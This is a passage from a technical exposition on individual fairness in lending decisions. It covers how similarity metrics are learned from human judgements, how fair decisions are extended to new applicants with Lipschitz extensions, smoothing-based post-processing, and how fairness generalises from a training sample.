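The arbiter still has to compare every new applicant with the representatives. To avoid this, Ilvento turns each distance into a series of yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant is within 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 of Ruth. Each question is a threshold function, which a classifier can try to learn from the files of applicants the arbiter has already placed, using the sorted and labelled lists as training examples.

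When Clara applies, the lender runs all of Ruth's classifiers on Clara's file. If they output no up to 0.4 and yes from 0.5 onwards, her distance from Ruth is rounded down to 0.4. Contradictions are settled by a vote, so one stray yes at 0.1 would change nothing, because the outputs at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 are all no. The lender does the same for every other representative and takes the largest difference, as before.

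The guarantee for the learned metric extends to new applicants from the same population as the training applicants. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the training, the metric overstates the distance between two applicants by α or more for at most a fraction ε of random pairs, where α is the largest gap between neighbouring thresholds.

The guarantee's one assumption is that each representative has a fixed number of thresholds, including 0, whose threshold functions an efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples to any accuracy, whatever the distribution of applicants. In plain terms, an applicant's file must contain enough information to predict the arbiter's judgement. The assumption fails for the borrower who missed three payments while in hospital if the arbiter knows about the hospital stay but the lender's files don't include it.

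Ilvento argues that if arbiters agree with each other but no algorithm can learn their judgements, the metric may be too complex to take humans out of the decision, and that automating such decisions is "a privilege and not a right".

Even when the assumption holds, a small share ε doesn't rule out important errors. If applicants have hidden counterparts, for example, a learned metric could get almost every random pair right and still miss every applicant's exact match.

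The number of human judgements needed is a more practical problem. The full procedure splits its failure probability between the choice of representatives and the training, which raises the number of representatives from 156 to 173. With ten thresholds each, the lender needs 1,730 classifiers. To keep ε at 5%, the proof requires each classifier to be wrong about no more than one applicant in roughly 69,000. Learning to that accuracy normally takes at least tens of thousands of examples, and sorting 70,000 people around each of 173 representatives would take something like 190 million triplet queries. The proof uses worst-case bounds at every step, so a real system might need far fewer queries, but Ilvento's paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiments to show how many. Ilvento suggests that in practice it may be better to assume some structure for the metric and use some of the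 human judgements to measure the error.

### Distances from a formula

The most common assumption is that the metric is a Mahalanobis metric. Describe each person by a list of d numbers, φ, and let Σ be a d-by-d matrix. The squared distance between two people is

d(x, y)² = (φ(x) − φ(y))ᵀ Σ (φ(x) − φ(y)).

If Σ is diagonal, each diagonal entry is the weight of one feature, and a weight of 0 makes the metric ignore that feature. Off-diagonal entries give weight to combinations of features, such as high income with high debt. With 20 features, Σ has 210 distinct entries. Once the lender knows them, it can compute the distance between any two people, including two who apply next year.

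In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) estimate the matrix from two types of data. For both methods, they call people "comparable" if they differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the task.

FACE (Factor Analysis of Comparable Embeddings) needs groups of comparable examples. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that each person's features are the sum of a sensitive part, a relevant part and noise. The relevant part hardly varies within a comparable group, so most of the variation must come from the sensitive part. FACE subtracts each group's average, finds the directions in which members still differ most, and builds a matrix that gives those directions no weight in the metric. If comparable borrowers differed mainly in a feature correlated with their neighbourhood's ethnic make-up, the learned metric would disregard that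 feature for all borrowers.

EXPLORE, short for Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression, requires pairs of people that a judge has marked as comparable or not. It treats the judge's answers as partly random, with the probability of calling two people comparable given by 2/(1 + e^(d²)), where d is the distance between them. This probability is 1 at distance 0, about 54% at distance 1 and under 4% at distance 2. An algorithm then searches for the matrix that makes the recorded answers most likely. Because the likelihood is concave, the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that is worse than the best solution.

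### What the two methods guarantee

For FACE, Mukherjee and colleagues bound the error of the matrix by the sum of two terms. One shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many comparable pairs halve it. The other is a bias of 1/(q − 1) that more data does not reduce, where q measures the smallest variation along the sensitive directions relative to the largest variation from everything else. The bias is 0.1 when q is 11, but rises to 1 when q is 2, which is the largest error a matrix of this kind can have. FACE thus works well when the people in each group are alike in relevant ways, and gets worse as they differ more. The user also has to know the number of sensitive directions in advance.

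EXPLORE has no such bias term if judges answer as the model assumes and the features are bounded. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It handles messy pairs better, but it can't make full use of a large comparable group.

An error bound on the matrix is useful because it applies to every pair of people, including pairs who were in nobody's data. If no two people's feature lists are more than R apart, an error of e in the matrix changes any squared distance by at most e · R². The error can go in either direction, and it does the most harm for similar people, the ones individual fairness is meant to protect. With e = 0.1 and R = 1, a true distance of 0.1 can be estimated as high as 0.33, because the estimate of its square can be 0.11 instead of 0.01. A cautious lender could subtract e · R² from every squared distance to get a submetric, but this would treat many somewhat similar people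 as identical.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that related words lie close together. They gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group. They gave EXPLORE 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of one positive and one negative word as incomparable. They then ran ten standard tests of association. Three tests cover harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, and these associations remained. The other seven cover unwanted associations, such as African American names with unpleasant words. EXPLORE and the version of FACE that removes 50 directions each eliminated five of the seven. Some of those eliminated did not involve names, such as the link between science and male terms, so the learned metrics carried over to words outside the comparison data. The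 link between mathematics and male terms remained under every version.

Their other EXPLORE experiment predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using a dataset of 48,842 people. They trained a classifier to be fair under the learned metric, then changed only each person's marital status. Its predictions stayed the same in 96.6% of cases, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary classifier. The fair classifier's balanced accuracy was 79.4%, down from the ordinary classifier's 82.9%.

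The pairs in this experiment were labeled by a rule rather than by human judges. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income group, and as incomparable if their income groups differed. This is convenient, but it builds the recorded outcomes into the definition of similarity. If discrimination had kept some women below $50,000, the rule would label them incomparable to the men they should resemble.

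### Learning the matrix from triplets

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, combine the Mahalanobis formula with Ilvento's triplet queries, which are easy to answer because a judge only says whether b or c is closer to a and gives no numbers. Their method allows for judges' mistakes by using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. In this model, a correct answer becomes more likely as the difference between the squared distances of b and c from a grows. If b and c are equally far from a, the judge picks either with probability 50%. If their squared distances differ by 1, the judge names the closer one 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

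Finding the most likely matrix is harder here than in EXPLORE, because Olson and colleagues search for a matrix of low rank, one that depends on only a few combinations of features. This search can get stuck at a matrix that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so they begin with a rough estimate. For each person, they treat the answers as the results of a tournament among everybody else and use an existing ranking method to recover approximate distances. They compute a starting matrix from those distances and improve it with gradient descent. They prove that, from this starting point, the error shrinks quickly until it is on the order of 1/n, where n is the number of people.

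The theorem assumes that judges answer a fixed share of all possible triplets. The synthetic experiments simulated 120 people with 20 features each and included each possible triplet with probability 1/2, which comes to about 840,000 answers. At a hundred answers a day, a panel would need more than 33 years of work to provide that many, but it could judge all 7,140 pairs of those people directly in less than four months. The matrix has rank 3 and only 57 free numbers, so a smaller sample of triplets might well be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

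A computer generated all the answers from a randomly chosen true matrix. The estimates converged to that matrix on the synthetic data and on three real datasets about employment, credit card default and diabetes. Olson and colleagues then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and checked them under the true one. Their measure compares a network's loss on a person with its loss on a similar person chosen to make the network perform badly, and values near 1 indicate fairness. On the credit card data it was 0.998 under the estimated metric and 1.003 under the true one, and the two values differed by at most 0.6% in every setting. A small error in the matrix therefore seems to have little effect on the network's fairness, at least when judges behave exactly as the model assumes.

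Triplets also don't determine the metric's scale. They show who is closer to whom, but applying the Lipschitz condition requires knowing whether a distance permits a gap of five percentage points or fifty. The Bradley-Terry model does produce a scale, but that scale depends on how often judges err. A more careful panel would err less often, so the fitted distances would be larger, and a lender that used them directly could treat the same two applicants more differently. Someone still has to decide how large a gap a distance of 0.1 permits, and a few of Ilvento's numerical queries could settle this.

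### Spreading known similarities over a graph

Some data come with connections between people, such as friendships or joint publications. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, use these connections when judges have assessed only a small share of the pairs. They don't assume a formula for the distance. Their method alternates between two phases:

1. A graph neural network, which computes a representation of each person from that person's features and connections, learns to predict a label. It pays a penalty whenever two people known to be similar get different representations.
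2. A second model uses these representations to guess which other pairs are similar. The method adds the likeliest pairs to the list, together with some random ones, and returns to the first phase.

The random pairs are needed because the second model otherwise keeps proposing people who are already on the list. Wrongly marking a random pair as similar understates the distance between the two people, so it should mostly harm accuracy. The results on a network of co-authors are consistent with this. The measure of unfairness fell from about 32,600 without a fairness penalty to 8,000 with the first phase alone and 2,800 with the full method. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.88 and then to 0.78.

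Salganik and colleagues report that their method had the best balance of accuracy and fairness on five of six graphs and nearly tied for first on the sixth. But on Cora, a small citation network, an existing method that uses only the known similarities had less unfairness than the full method (239 against 261) at the same accuracy.

For a lender, the main limitation is that all the test cases were already in the graph during training. The experiments do show similarity spreading to people nobody had judged, but those people had features and connections on file from the start, while Clara has neither until she applies. The known similarities were calculated from people's features, so these experiments, too, involved no human judges.

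### For and against a fixed formula

The main reason to assume a formula is that it can reduce the number of representatives needed. A general metric can require hundreds of them, plus a classifier for every threshold. If the metric is ordinary distance in a plane, three well-placed representatives are enough, because exact distances from three points determine a person's position. A formula also gives distances for new applicants immediately, and a regulator can publish its matrix for others to inspect.

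Human judgements of similarity may have a simple structure. Ilvento points out that an admissions officer cannot hold two complete applications in mind and compare them line by line. The officer more likely condenses each application into a few qualities, such as talent and work ethic, and compares those. The true metric would then have few dimensions, even though the files have hundreds of entries.

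A Mahalanobis metric depends only on the difference between two feature lists. If credit score is one of the features, two otherwise identical applicants with scores of 610 and 630 are as far apart as two with scores of 790 and 810. A panel might well think a 20-point gap matters around 620 but not around 800. No matrix can represent that judgment, so a lender that fits one will overstate distances at the top of the scale, understate them at the bottom, or both. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because the estimate converges to the best-fitting matrix, which is still wrong. The error bounds don't include this error because they assume the formula is correct.

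Mukherjee and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They apply the formula to features that a neural network has learned, and such networks often turn curved relationships in the raw data into straight ones. The method then assumes that the network represents everything relevant to similarity, and the network's training data has its own biases.

A lender can at least check the formula by asking a panel for numerical distances for 300 fresh random pairs. If the formula overstates none of them, the lender can be 95% confident that it overstates fewer than 1% of pairs in the same population. That seems like few queries compared with the number needed to learn the metric. Other researchers avoid the issue by never recovering a metric. They train a decision rule directly on sampled distances or judged pairs, or have an auditor object to unfair decisions as they occur.

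### When judges disagree

Every method that relies on human answers needs a way to handle conflicting ones. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests building a submetric for each arbiter and using the smallest distance for every pair. A decision rule that is fair under the smallest distance is fair by every arbiter's standard, but a single arbiter who considers all applicants identical would force the rule to treat everyone the same. If the largest distance were used instead, a single arbiter who sees vast differences everywhere could permit almost any treatment. Keeping the submetrics separate also lets a regulator replace one arbiter without repeating the others' work.

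Ilvento thinks large disagreements call for discussion, but would also worry about a panel that never disagreed. Large disagreements may come from differences in expertise, mistakes, or a real lack of consensus in society. In the last case, a fair procedure may be preferable to any metric.

EXPLORE and the Bradley-Terry model treat disagreement among judges as random noise around one true metric. This is reasonable if the judges are just careless, but much less so if 70% of them think a gap in employment matters and 30% think it doesn't, because the fitted matrix will then be a compromise that neither group holds. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that in many areas people agree about fairness more than they disagree, which is plausible for baby names, and they aim to encode what people agree on.

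Shared bias is worse than disagreement because it can't be detected from the answers alone. If most arbiters unconsciously place applicants with foreign names a little further from everyone else, collecting more answers only gives a more precise estimate of the biased metric. Ilvento proposes a spot check that starts by asking an arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should affect a particular comparison. If the answer is no, other arbiters judge the same comparison with the attribute removed or changed, to see whether their judgements differ. The way questions are presented can also affect the answers. Comparing hundreds of people with the same representative may anchor the arbiter's judgement, and a file that mentions a year away from school without giving the reason encourages the arbiter to guess it.

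Wang, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues (2019) collected judgements from people in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data with Human Supervision*. COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They fitted several metric-learning methods to the judgements and found that the learned metrics did better on various criteria than simple baselines such as Euclidean distance. This is evidence that human answers about a contested task contain a pattern that an algorithm can learn. It is not evidence that the pattern is fair, because the study assumed that the people who supplied the judgements followed the principle of treating similar defendants similarly.

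### Whose moral judgement

The philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) makes this a general objection in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* Deciding which loan applicants are similar requires first deciding which differences should count, and that is a moral judgement. A similarity metric therefore can't define fairness, because it already depends on someone's view of what is fair. Fleisher adds that learning the metric from people risks encoding their implicit biases. For many tasks, the relevant values may also have no common measure, in which case there is no correct metric for the experts to report.

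Dwork and colleagues conceded much of this from the beginning. They expected any real metric to be only society's best current approximation, and noted that their method works with whatever metric it is given. They argue that lenders and universities already use metrics, so making one public would at least let people criticise it. Ilvento adds that people are more likely to reach agreement on whether two particular applicants are alike than on principles or group statistics.

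These replies seem good enough to justify individual fairness as a tool, a role Fleisher accepts for it alongside other methods, but they don't justify it as a definition of fairness. They are also weaker for new applicants than for people the panel has judged. Critics can examine the panel's verdict on Ann and Ben, but a formula or a set of classifiers produced Clara's distances, and nobody has judged whether they are right for her.

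Values without a common measure pose a harder problem. An arbiter who can't weigh one applicant's illness against another's talent might call the comparison too close to decide. Ilvento's relaxed model would then treat the two distances as nearly equal, even though the arbiter never judged them to be so. The cautious choice for fairness is to set the distance between such applicants to 0, but this obliges the lender to treat them identically, which is a moral judgement the arbiter declined to make.

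## Extending a fixed set of fair decisions to a new applicant

Suppose the lender now knows a new applicant's distance from every training applicant, either from a panel's judgments or from a learned metric. It has already assigned fair approval probabilities to the training applicants and wants to keep them fixed. It needs a probability for the new applicant that satisfies the Lipschitz condition with every training applicant. For yes/no decisions, such a probability always exists if the distances obey the triangle inequality, and the lender can find one with one addition and one subtraction per training applicant.

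The solution is a Lipschitz extension, a function on all people that agrees with given values for some of them and satisfies the Lipschitz condition for everyone. The mathematicians Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney each published a way to construct one in 1934.

### The fair range for one newcomer

Cara is a new applicant at distance 0.2 from Ann and 0.4 from Ben. Her approval probability can differ from each of theirs by at most the distance between them. Ann's probability is 0.9, so Cara's must be at least 0.7. Ben's is 0.4, so hers must be at most 0.8. Any probability from 0.7 to 0.8 meets both conditions.

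In general, a training applicant with probability pᵢ at distance dᵢ from the newcomer allows anything from pᵢ − dᵢ to pᵢ + dᵢ. The newcomer's fair range therefore has these two ends:

- The lowest fair probability is the largest of the values pᵢ − dᵢ, or 0 if that is negative.
- The highest fair probability is the smallest of the values pᵢ + dᵢ, or 1 if that is above 1.

Each additional training applicant either narrows the range or leaves it unchanged. In *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) use the same formulas to forecast breeding results on pig farms, and note that the nearest known case limits the width of the range. For the lender, the range is at most twice as wide as the new applicant's distance from the nearest training applicant. An exact match for Ann must get 0.9, while someone at distance 1 from every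 training applicant can get anything from 0 to 1.

### Why the formulas work

The first thing to prove is that the range is never empty. Take a newcomer x and any two training applicants i and j. The table is fair, so pᵢ − pⱼ ≤ d(i, j), and by the triangle inequality d(i, j) ≤ d(i, x) + d(x, j). Combining the two and rearranging gives

pᵢ − d(i, x) ≤ pⱼ + d(x, j).

So no training applicant's lower limit is above any other's upper limit, and the largest lower limit is at most the smallest upper limit. Restricting the range to values between 0 and 1 still leaves at least one value, because all the table's probabilities are between 0 and 1, so no lower limit is above 1 and no upper limit is below 0.

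The second thing to prove is that newcomers are treated fairly relative to each other. Suppose the lender always uses the top of the range, U(x). For two newcomers x and y, let j be the training applicant who sets y's upper limit, so that U(y) = pⱼ + d(y, j). The same applicant also limits x, so

U(x) ≤ pⱼ + d(x, j) ≤ pⱼ + d(y, j) + d(x, y) = U(y) + d(x, y).

Swapping x and y shows that U(x) and U(y) differ by at most d(x, y). The same argument works for the bottom of the range. Cutting two numbers off at 0 and 1 never moves them further apart, so the bound still holds afterward.

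This guarantee covers every pair of people, including two new applicants the lender had not seen when it made the table, so it still holds if the population changes. But any error in a learned metric carries over to the decisions.

### Two newcomers who are the same

The proof assumes that the lender uses the same end of the range for everyone. Choosing freely within the range can be unfair. Say Dora applies the next day and is at distance 0 from Cara, so her range is also 0.7 to 0.8. If the lender gives Cara 0.8 and Dora 0.7, both are treated fairly relative to Ann and Ben but not relative to each other.

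A lender that minimises its expected loss separately for each new applicant can easily treat two people differently even if they are identical under the fairness metric. The expected loss is linear in the approval probability, so it is lowest at one end of the range, which is the top for people the lender wants to approve and the bottom for people it wants to reject. The loss function may contain the lender's prejudices, so minimising it can lead to different decisions for the two people.

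Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2018) give a similar warning about a fast approximate method in *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension*. The method computes each new value separately, and they note that the values for two new applicants may not come from a single approximately Lipschitz function.

One remedy is to fix a formula in advance. Karacam, Mio and Okutan (2025) choose the midpoint of the range for new data points in *Observable Covariance and Principal Observable Analysis for Data on Metric Spaces*, which would give both Cara and Dora 0.75. Any other mix of the two ends is also fair, as long as the proportions are the same for everyone. The choice makes little difference to Cara, but a great deal to someone who resembles nobody in the table:

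| Formula | Cara | Newcomer at distance 1 from everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the range | 0.7 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Top of the range | 0.8 | 1 |

All three formulas satisfy the Lipschitz condition. But a lender that always uses the lowest value the condition allows will reject anyone sufficiently unlike its past applicants, and those people may well belong to a group missing from its sample.

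The other remedy is to add each newcomer to the table. Once Cara has 0.8, Dora's range shrinks to 0.8. Sanjuan and colleagues prove that there is always a fair value for the next newcomer, because adding a fair row to a fair table keeps the table fair. Their forecasting method records each new observation in the table as the closest value within its range. A lender could do the same with a credit model's output. If the model gave Cara 0.3, the lender would record 0.7.

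This leaves the lender more freedom than a fixed formula, but it makes the order of applications matter. Suppose Eve is 0.1 from Cara and 0.3 from both Ann and Ben, and the decisions for Ann and Ben alone would limit her to a range of 0.6 to 0.7. If Cara applies first and gets 0.8, Eve must get 0.7. If Eve applies first and gets 0.6, Cara must get 0.7. When several people apply at once, the lender has to decide on them together, because the newcomers' decisions also constrain one another. A fixed formula avoids both problems, and the lender can apply it without keeping the newcomers' files.

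### Distances that break the triangle inequality

The definition of individual fairness in the 2012 paper doesn't require the triangle inequality, but the extension does. Suppose Ann and Ben are at distance 1 and have probabilities of 1 and 0. A newcomer at distance 0 from both would need a probability of 1 to match Ann's and a probability of 0 to match Ben's. If she had been on the list from the start, the linear program would have given all three the same probability, but Ann's and Ben's are already fixed.

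Two of the precautions for learned metrics can produce such distances. The first is to use the smallest distance when arbiters disagree. Suppose one arbiter thinks the newcomer is identical to Ann, another thinks she is identical to Ben, and both place Ann and Ben 1 apart. The smallest distances then put the newcomer 0 from each of them, while Ann and Ben remain 1 apart. The second precaution is to subtract a safety margin from every distance. If Ann and Ben are 0.6 apart and the newcomer is 0.3 from each, subtracting 0.1 leaves Ann and Ben 0.5 apart and the newcomer 0.2 from each. With Ann at 0.9 and Ben at 0.4, the newcomer needs at least 0.7 to be within 0.2 of Ann and at most 0.6 to be within 0.2 of Ben. The best compromise, 0.65, breaks both limits by 0.05.

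A Mahalanobis metric always obeys the triangle inequality, and so does Ilvento's metric based on distances from representatives, at least before anyone subtracts a margin from it. For other distances, a lender can replace each one with the length of the shortest route between the two people, either direct or through others. The new distances obey the inequality and are never longer than the old ones, so a rule that is fair under them is also fair under the originals. The lender has to do this before it makes the table, and a later applicant can still create a shorter route between two people who already have very different decisions.

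### Three outcomes

When there are more than two outcomes, there may be no fair decision for a new applicant even if the metric obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a company advertises three credit cards, and each of three training applicants is certain to see a different one. The total variation distance between any two of their treatments is 1, which is fair if the applicants themselves are 1 apart. A new applicant is 0.5 from each of them, which satisfies the triangle inequality because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. To be treated fairly, the new applicant would have to see each card with probability at least 0.5, which is impossible because the three probabilities would add up to at least 1.5.

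The distance between the newcomer's treatment and that of an applicant certain to see a given card equals 1 minus the newcomer's probability of seeing that card. To stay within 0.5 of all three applicants, she would need a probability of at least 0.5 for each card, but those probabilities would add up to at least 1.5, and they can total only 1. The best the company can do is show her each card with probability 1/3. Her treatment is then 2/3 away from each of theirs, which is 1/6 more than fairness allows.

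The company could satisfy any two of the three applicants by showing the newcomer each of those two applicants' cards half the time. For yes/no decisions, if every pair of training applicants can be satisfied, all of them can be satisfied at once. This is because each training applicant allows an interval on a line, and if every two of these intervals overlap, they all share a point. But distributions over three outcomes fill a triangle, and regions of a triangle can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

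The formulas therefore work for decisions that can be expressed as a single number, such as an approval probability or an interest rate. A company with three cards could first make a fair yes/no decision and then use a fixed random procedure to choose a card based on the answer. Dwork and colleagues point out that any such step preserves fairness. But this method could not have produced the table above, because it can't assign three people three different cards with certainty.

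### Copying the nearest applicant

A simpler method is to give each newcomer the same treatment as the most similar training applicant. This always produces a valid treatment, with any number of outcomes. Dwork and colleagues use it to extend a rule from a subset of people to everyone else, when each person is within ε of somebody in the subset. Let x′ and y′ be the nearest neighbours of x and y. The difference in treatment is then at most

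d(x′, y′) ≤ d(x, y) + d(x, x′) + d(y, y′) ≤ d(x, y) + 2ε.

They state the result for another measure of the difference between treatments, but the argument works equally well for total variation distance.

Ann is Cara's nearest neighbour, so Cara gets a probability of 0.9. That is 0.5 more than Ben gets, although she is only 0.4 away from him. The full error of 2ε can occur between two newcomers. For example, two nearly identical people could be about halfway between Ann and Ben, one slightly closer to Ann and the other to Ben. Each is about 0.25 from the nearest training applicant, but one gets 0.9 and the other 0.4, a difference of 0.5. The cut-off problem has returned, because the boundary between the two neighbourhoods now acts as a cut-off.

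If every new applicant were within 0.02 of a training applicant, the error would be at most four percentage points, and a lender might accept that for the sake of simplicity. The lender can also measure the distance to the nearest training applicant when each new person applies, and send the distant cases to a person. For yes/no decisions under a true metric, I see little reason to accept even that error, since the midpoint formula uses the same distances and has no such error.

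### Smoothing over a similarity graph

Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021) start from a model that is already in use and correct its outputs without retraining it. In *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, they first consider the outputs closest to the model's own that satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair. They find that this is slow and costs too much accuracy, so they replace the strict condition with a penalty. If the model gives person i the output ŷᵢ, their method looks for corrected outputs fᵢ that minimise

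Σ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

The first sum, over people, keeps the corrections small. The second, over pairs of people, penalises different outputs for similar people. The weight wᵢⱼ is larger for more similar pairs and 0 for pairs beyond a chosen distance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weights form a similarity graph, and the penalty uses its graph Laplacian matrix.

For a newcomer, the method holds everyone else's output fixed and minimises the same expression for her alone. The solution is a weighted average of the model's output and her neighbours' corrected outputs:

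f = (ŷ + λ Σ wⱼ fⱼ) / (1 + λ Σ wⱼ).

Suppose the model gives Cara 0.3, λ is 1, and her weights are 1 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. Her corrected output is (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.2) / 2.5 = 0.56. This is much closer to Ann's 0.9 than 0.3 was, but still below the fair range of 0.7 to 0.8. Her output would be in that range if λ were 8 or more. But if both weights were 1, it would stay below 0.65 for any λ.

New applicants whom the metric treats as identical can also get different results. If Dora's file differs from Cara's only in ways that the metric ignores, the model may still give her 0.8, and the method then corrects this to 0.76. The correction shrinks the gap between the two women from 0.5 to 0.2, but fairness requires it to be 0.

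Petersen and colleagues prove that, as the number of people grows and the weights concentrate on ever closer pairs, the penalty approaches an average of how steeply the outputs change around each person. This average can be small even if the outputs change steeply around a particular new applicant. One version of the penalty gives more weight to crowded parts of the population, while another weights the whole population evenly, which reduces the risk of a small group being overlooked.

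### How well smoothing worked

In two of their experiments, Petersen and colleagues corrected classifiers built on the language model BERT. One predicted people's occupations from short biographies, and consistency meant giving the same answer after a swap of names and gender pronouns. The other flagged toxic comments, and consistency meant giving the same answer for all 50 words in a list of identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim". The table compares the uncorrected model, smoothing, and SENSEI, which builds fairness into the training itself:

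| Task and method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations, uncorrected | 84.6% | 94.2% |
| Occupations, smoothing | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| Occupations, SENSEI | 84.3% | 97.7% |
| Toxic comments, uncorrected | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| Toxic comments, smoothing | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Toxic comments, SENSEI | 79.1% | 77.3% |

These are large gains in consistency for small losses in accuracy. But the experiments smoothed each test set together, with the altered copies included, so a biography could have its own altered copy as a neighbour. A real newcomer applies alone, and Petersen and colleagues describe the one-person update but don't report a test of it. We therefore can't tell much from these figures about how well it would work for Cara.

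A third experiment compared smoothing with enforcing the strict condition on every pair. The model rated words as positive or negative, and fairness required similar ratings for 94 personal names. At settings where the strict method was 89.4% accurate, smoothing reached 95%. Smoothing violated many of the strict limits, but nearly all the violations were between very dissimilar words, and none were between two names.

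Petersen and colleagues regard the limits on dissimilar pairs as unnecessary for this task. That is more debatable for a lender. If only close pairs count, Ben no longer restricts Cara, and she can have anything from 0.7 to 1. One argument for dropping the limits is that a panel may struggle to judge whether two quite different people are 0.4 or 0.6 apart. On the other hand, strict fairness between close neighbours often implies fairness between dissimilar people too. Karacam and colleagues prove that if distances are shortest routes through a network, a function that obeys the Lipschitz condition on every link obeys it for every pair. This result doesn't apply to smoothing, which allows small violations on each link that can add up along a route.

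### Computing cost

Finding the two ends of a newcomer's range takes one pass through the table, which is quick even for a million training applicants if each distance is easy to compute. If a panel has to supply the distances, the panel's time is the main limit. In *Efficient Classification for Metric Data*, Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2018) note that finding the exact nearest neighbour under an arbitrary metric takes time proportional to the number of known cases. An approximate search can be much faster when the data have a low doubling dimension, meaning that a few groups of half the radius can always cover everyone within a given radius. The search time then grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases.

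Their regression paper adds a shortcut, which is to round the known probabilities to a limited number of levels. Among training applicants with the same probability, only the one nearest the newcomer can set either end of the range. If the lender rounds to the nearest percentage point, at most 101 training applicants can affect a newcomer's range, though rounding introduces a small error.

Some other formulas take more computation. Avital, Efremenko and colleagues (2020), in *Non-parametric Binary regression in metric spaces with KL loss*, choose the value that minimizes the largest ratio of difference in treatment to distance. For Cara this value is about 0.73, which makes her difference in treatment from Ann 83% of the distance between them, and likewise for Ben. The straightforward way to find the value is to check every pair of training applicants.

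Making the table usually takes the most time. In the experiment with words and names, the strict method took 422 seconds for 757 items, and smoothing took 0.02 seconds. Smoothing the largest test set, about 236,000 comments, took nearly three and a half hours on a desktop computer. The time Avital and colleagues need to fit their probabilities grows slightly faster than the fourth power of the number of people, so doubling the list multiplies that time by more than 16.

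Lenders can avoid handling all the constraints at once. Sanjuan and colleagues solve the problem with only some of them, add the constraints for any pairs that break the condition, and solve it again until none do. The solution is then also optimal for the full problem. Gottlieb and colleagues keep only the constraints between people who are directly linked in a spanner. If the shortest route along these links between any two people is at most 1% longer than the direct distance, their difference in treatment can exceed its limit by at most 1%.

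### The price of fixed decisions

An extension carries mistakes in the table over to new applicants. If Ann's 0.9 is based on a false record, Cara still gets at least 0.7. The extension also limits how the lender can use its other information about Cara. Its credit model may give her 0.3, but the lowest value allowed is 0.7. Fairness requires this limit if the metric is right, but if the metric misses something relevant, such as a recent default, the lender loses accuracy unnecessarily.

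More training applicants reduce one kind of error, the gap between the probability a newcomer receives and her probability under an ideal fair rule. Suppose the table agrees with such a rule for the whole population. Her ideal probability then lies in her range, so the midpoint differs from it by at most half the range's width. That half-width is no more than her distance from the nearest training applicant.

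The table for Ann and Ben also contains an arbitrary choice, because approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give the lender the same expected loss as 0.5 and 0. Now suppose the lender wants to reject Cara and has a loss of 1 if it approves her. With the first table, her lowest fair probability is 0.7, and the total expected loss for the three applicants is 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.2. With the second table, her lowest fair probability is 0.3, and the total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8. No fair set of decisions for all three has a lower total, so fixing the second table before Cara applied would not have increased the lender's expected loss.

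If the lender instead wants to approve Cara, with a loss of 1 for rejecting her, the first table is better because its total loss is 0.7, compared with 1.1 for the second. Which table is better therefore depends on who applies next, so a lender that considers only the people already on its list has no basis for choosing between the tables.

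## Training a decision rule whose fairness generalises

A lender that extends a finished table also extends every arbitrary choice in it. Instead, the lender can train a rule from the start. It picks a family of formulas, such as linear functions of an applicant's features, and searches the family for an accurate formula that treats the training applicants fairly. That formula can still be unfair to new applicants, as the rule with a jump at a score of 0.55 showed. For several weakened versions of individual fairness, researchers have proved that fairness among the training applicants carries over to new ones if the sample is large enough and the family isn't too flexible.

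### Approximate metric-fairness

Rothblum and Yona tolerate a small share of unfair pairs. Let h(x) be the approval probability of applicant x. The rule h is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two applicants x and x′ drawn at random from the population,

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α.

The slack γ lets the approval probabilities of any pair differ by slightly more than the pair's distance, and α limits the share of pairs that exceed this allowance. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, at least 99% of random pairs have approval probabilities that differ by no more than their distance plus five percentage points. Setting both to zero requires perfect fairness, which no efficient algorithm can achieve for every metric while still making useful decisions.

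Rothblum and Yona call their goal probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) learning, after a standard theory of learning from random samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a rule that is (α, γ)-fair in the population and almost as accurate as the best rule in the family that meets a stricter fairness condition. In strong PACF learning, the stricter condition uses only slightly tighter values of α and γ. In relaxed PACF learning the values are much tighter, so the lender may get a less accurate rule than (α, γ)-fairness allows. Even in the relaxed version, the rule is about as accurate as the best perfectly fair rule in the family.

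### Counting each applicant once

A sample of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent evidence, because each applicant belongs to 999 of them. Including or excluding a single applicant whom the rule mistreats can therefore change the number of unfair pairs by hundreds.

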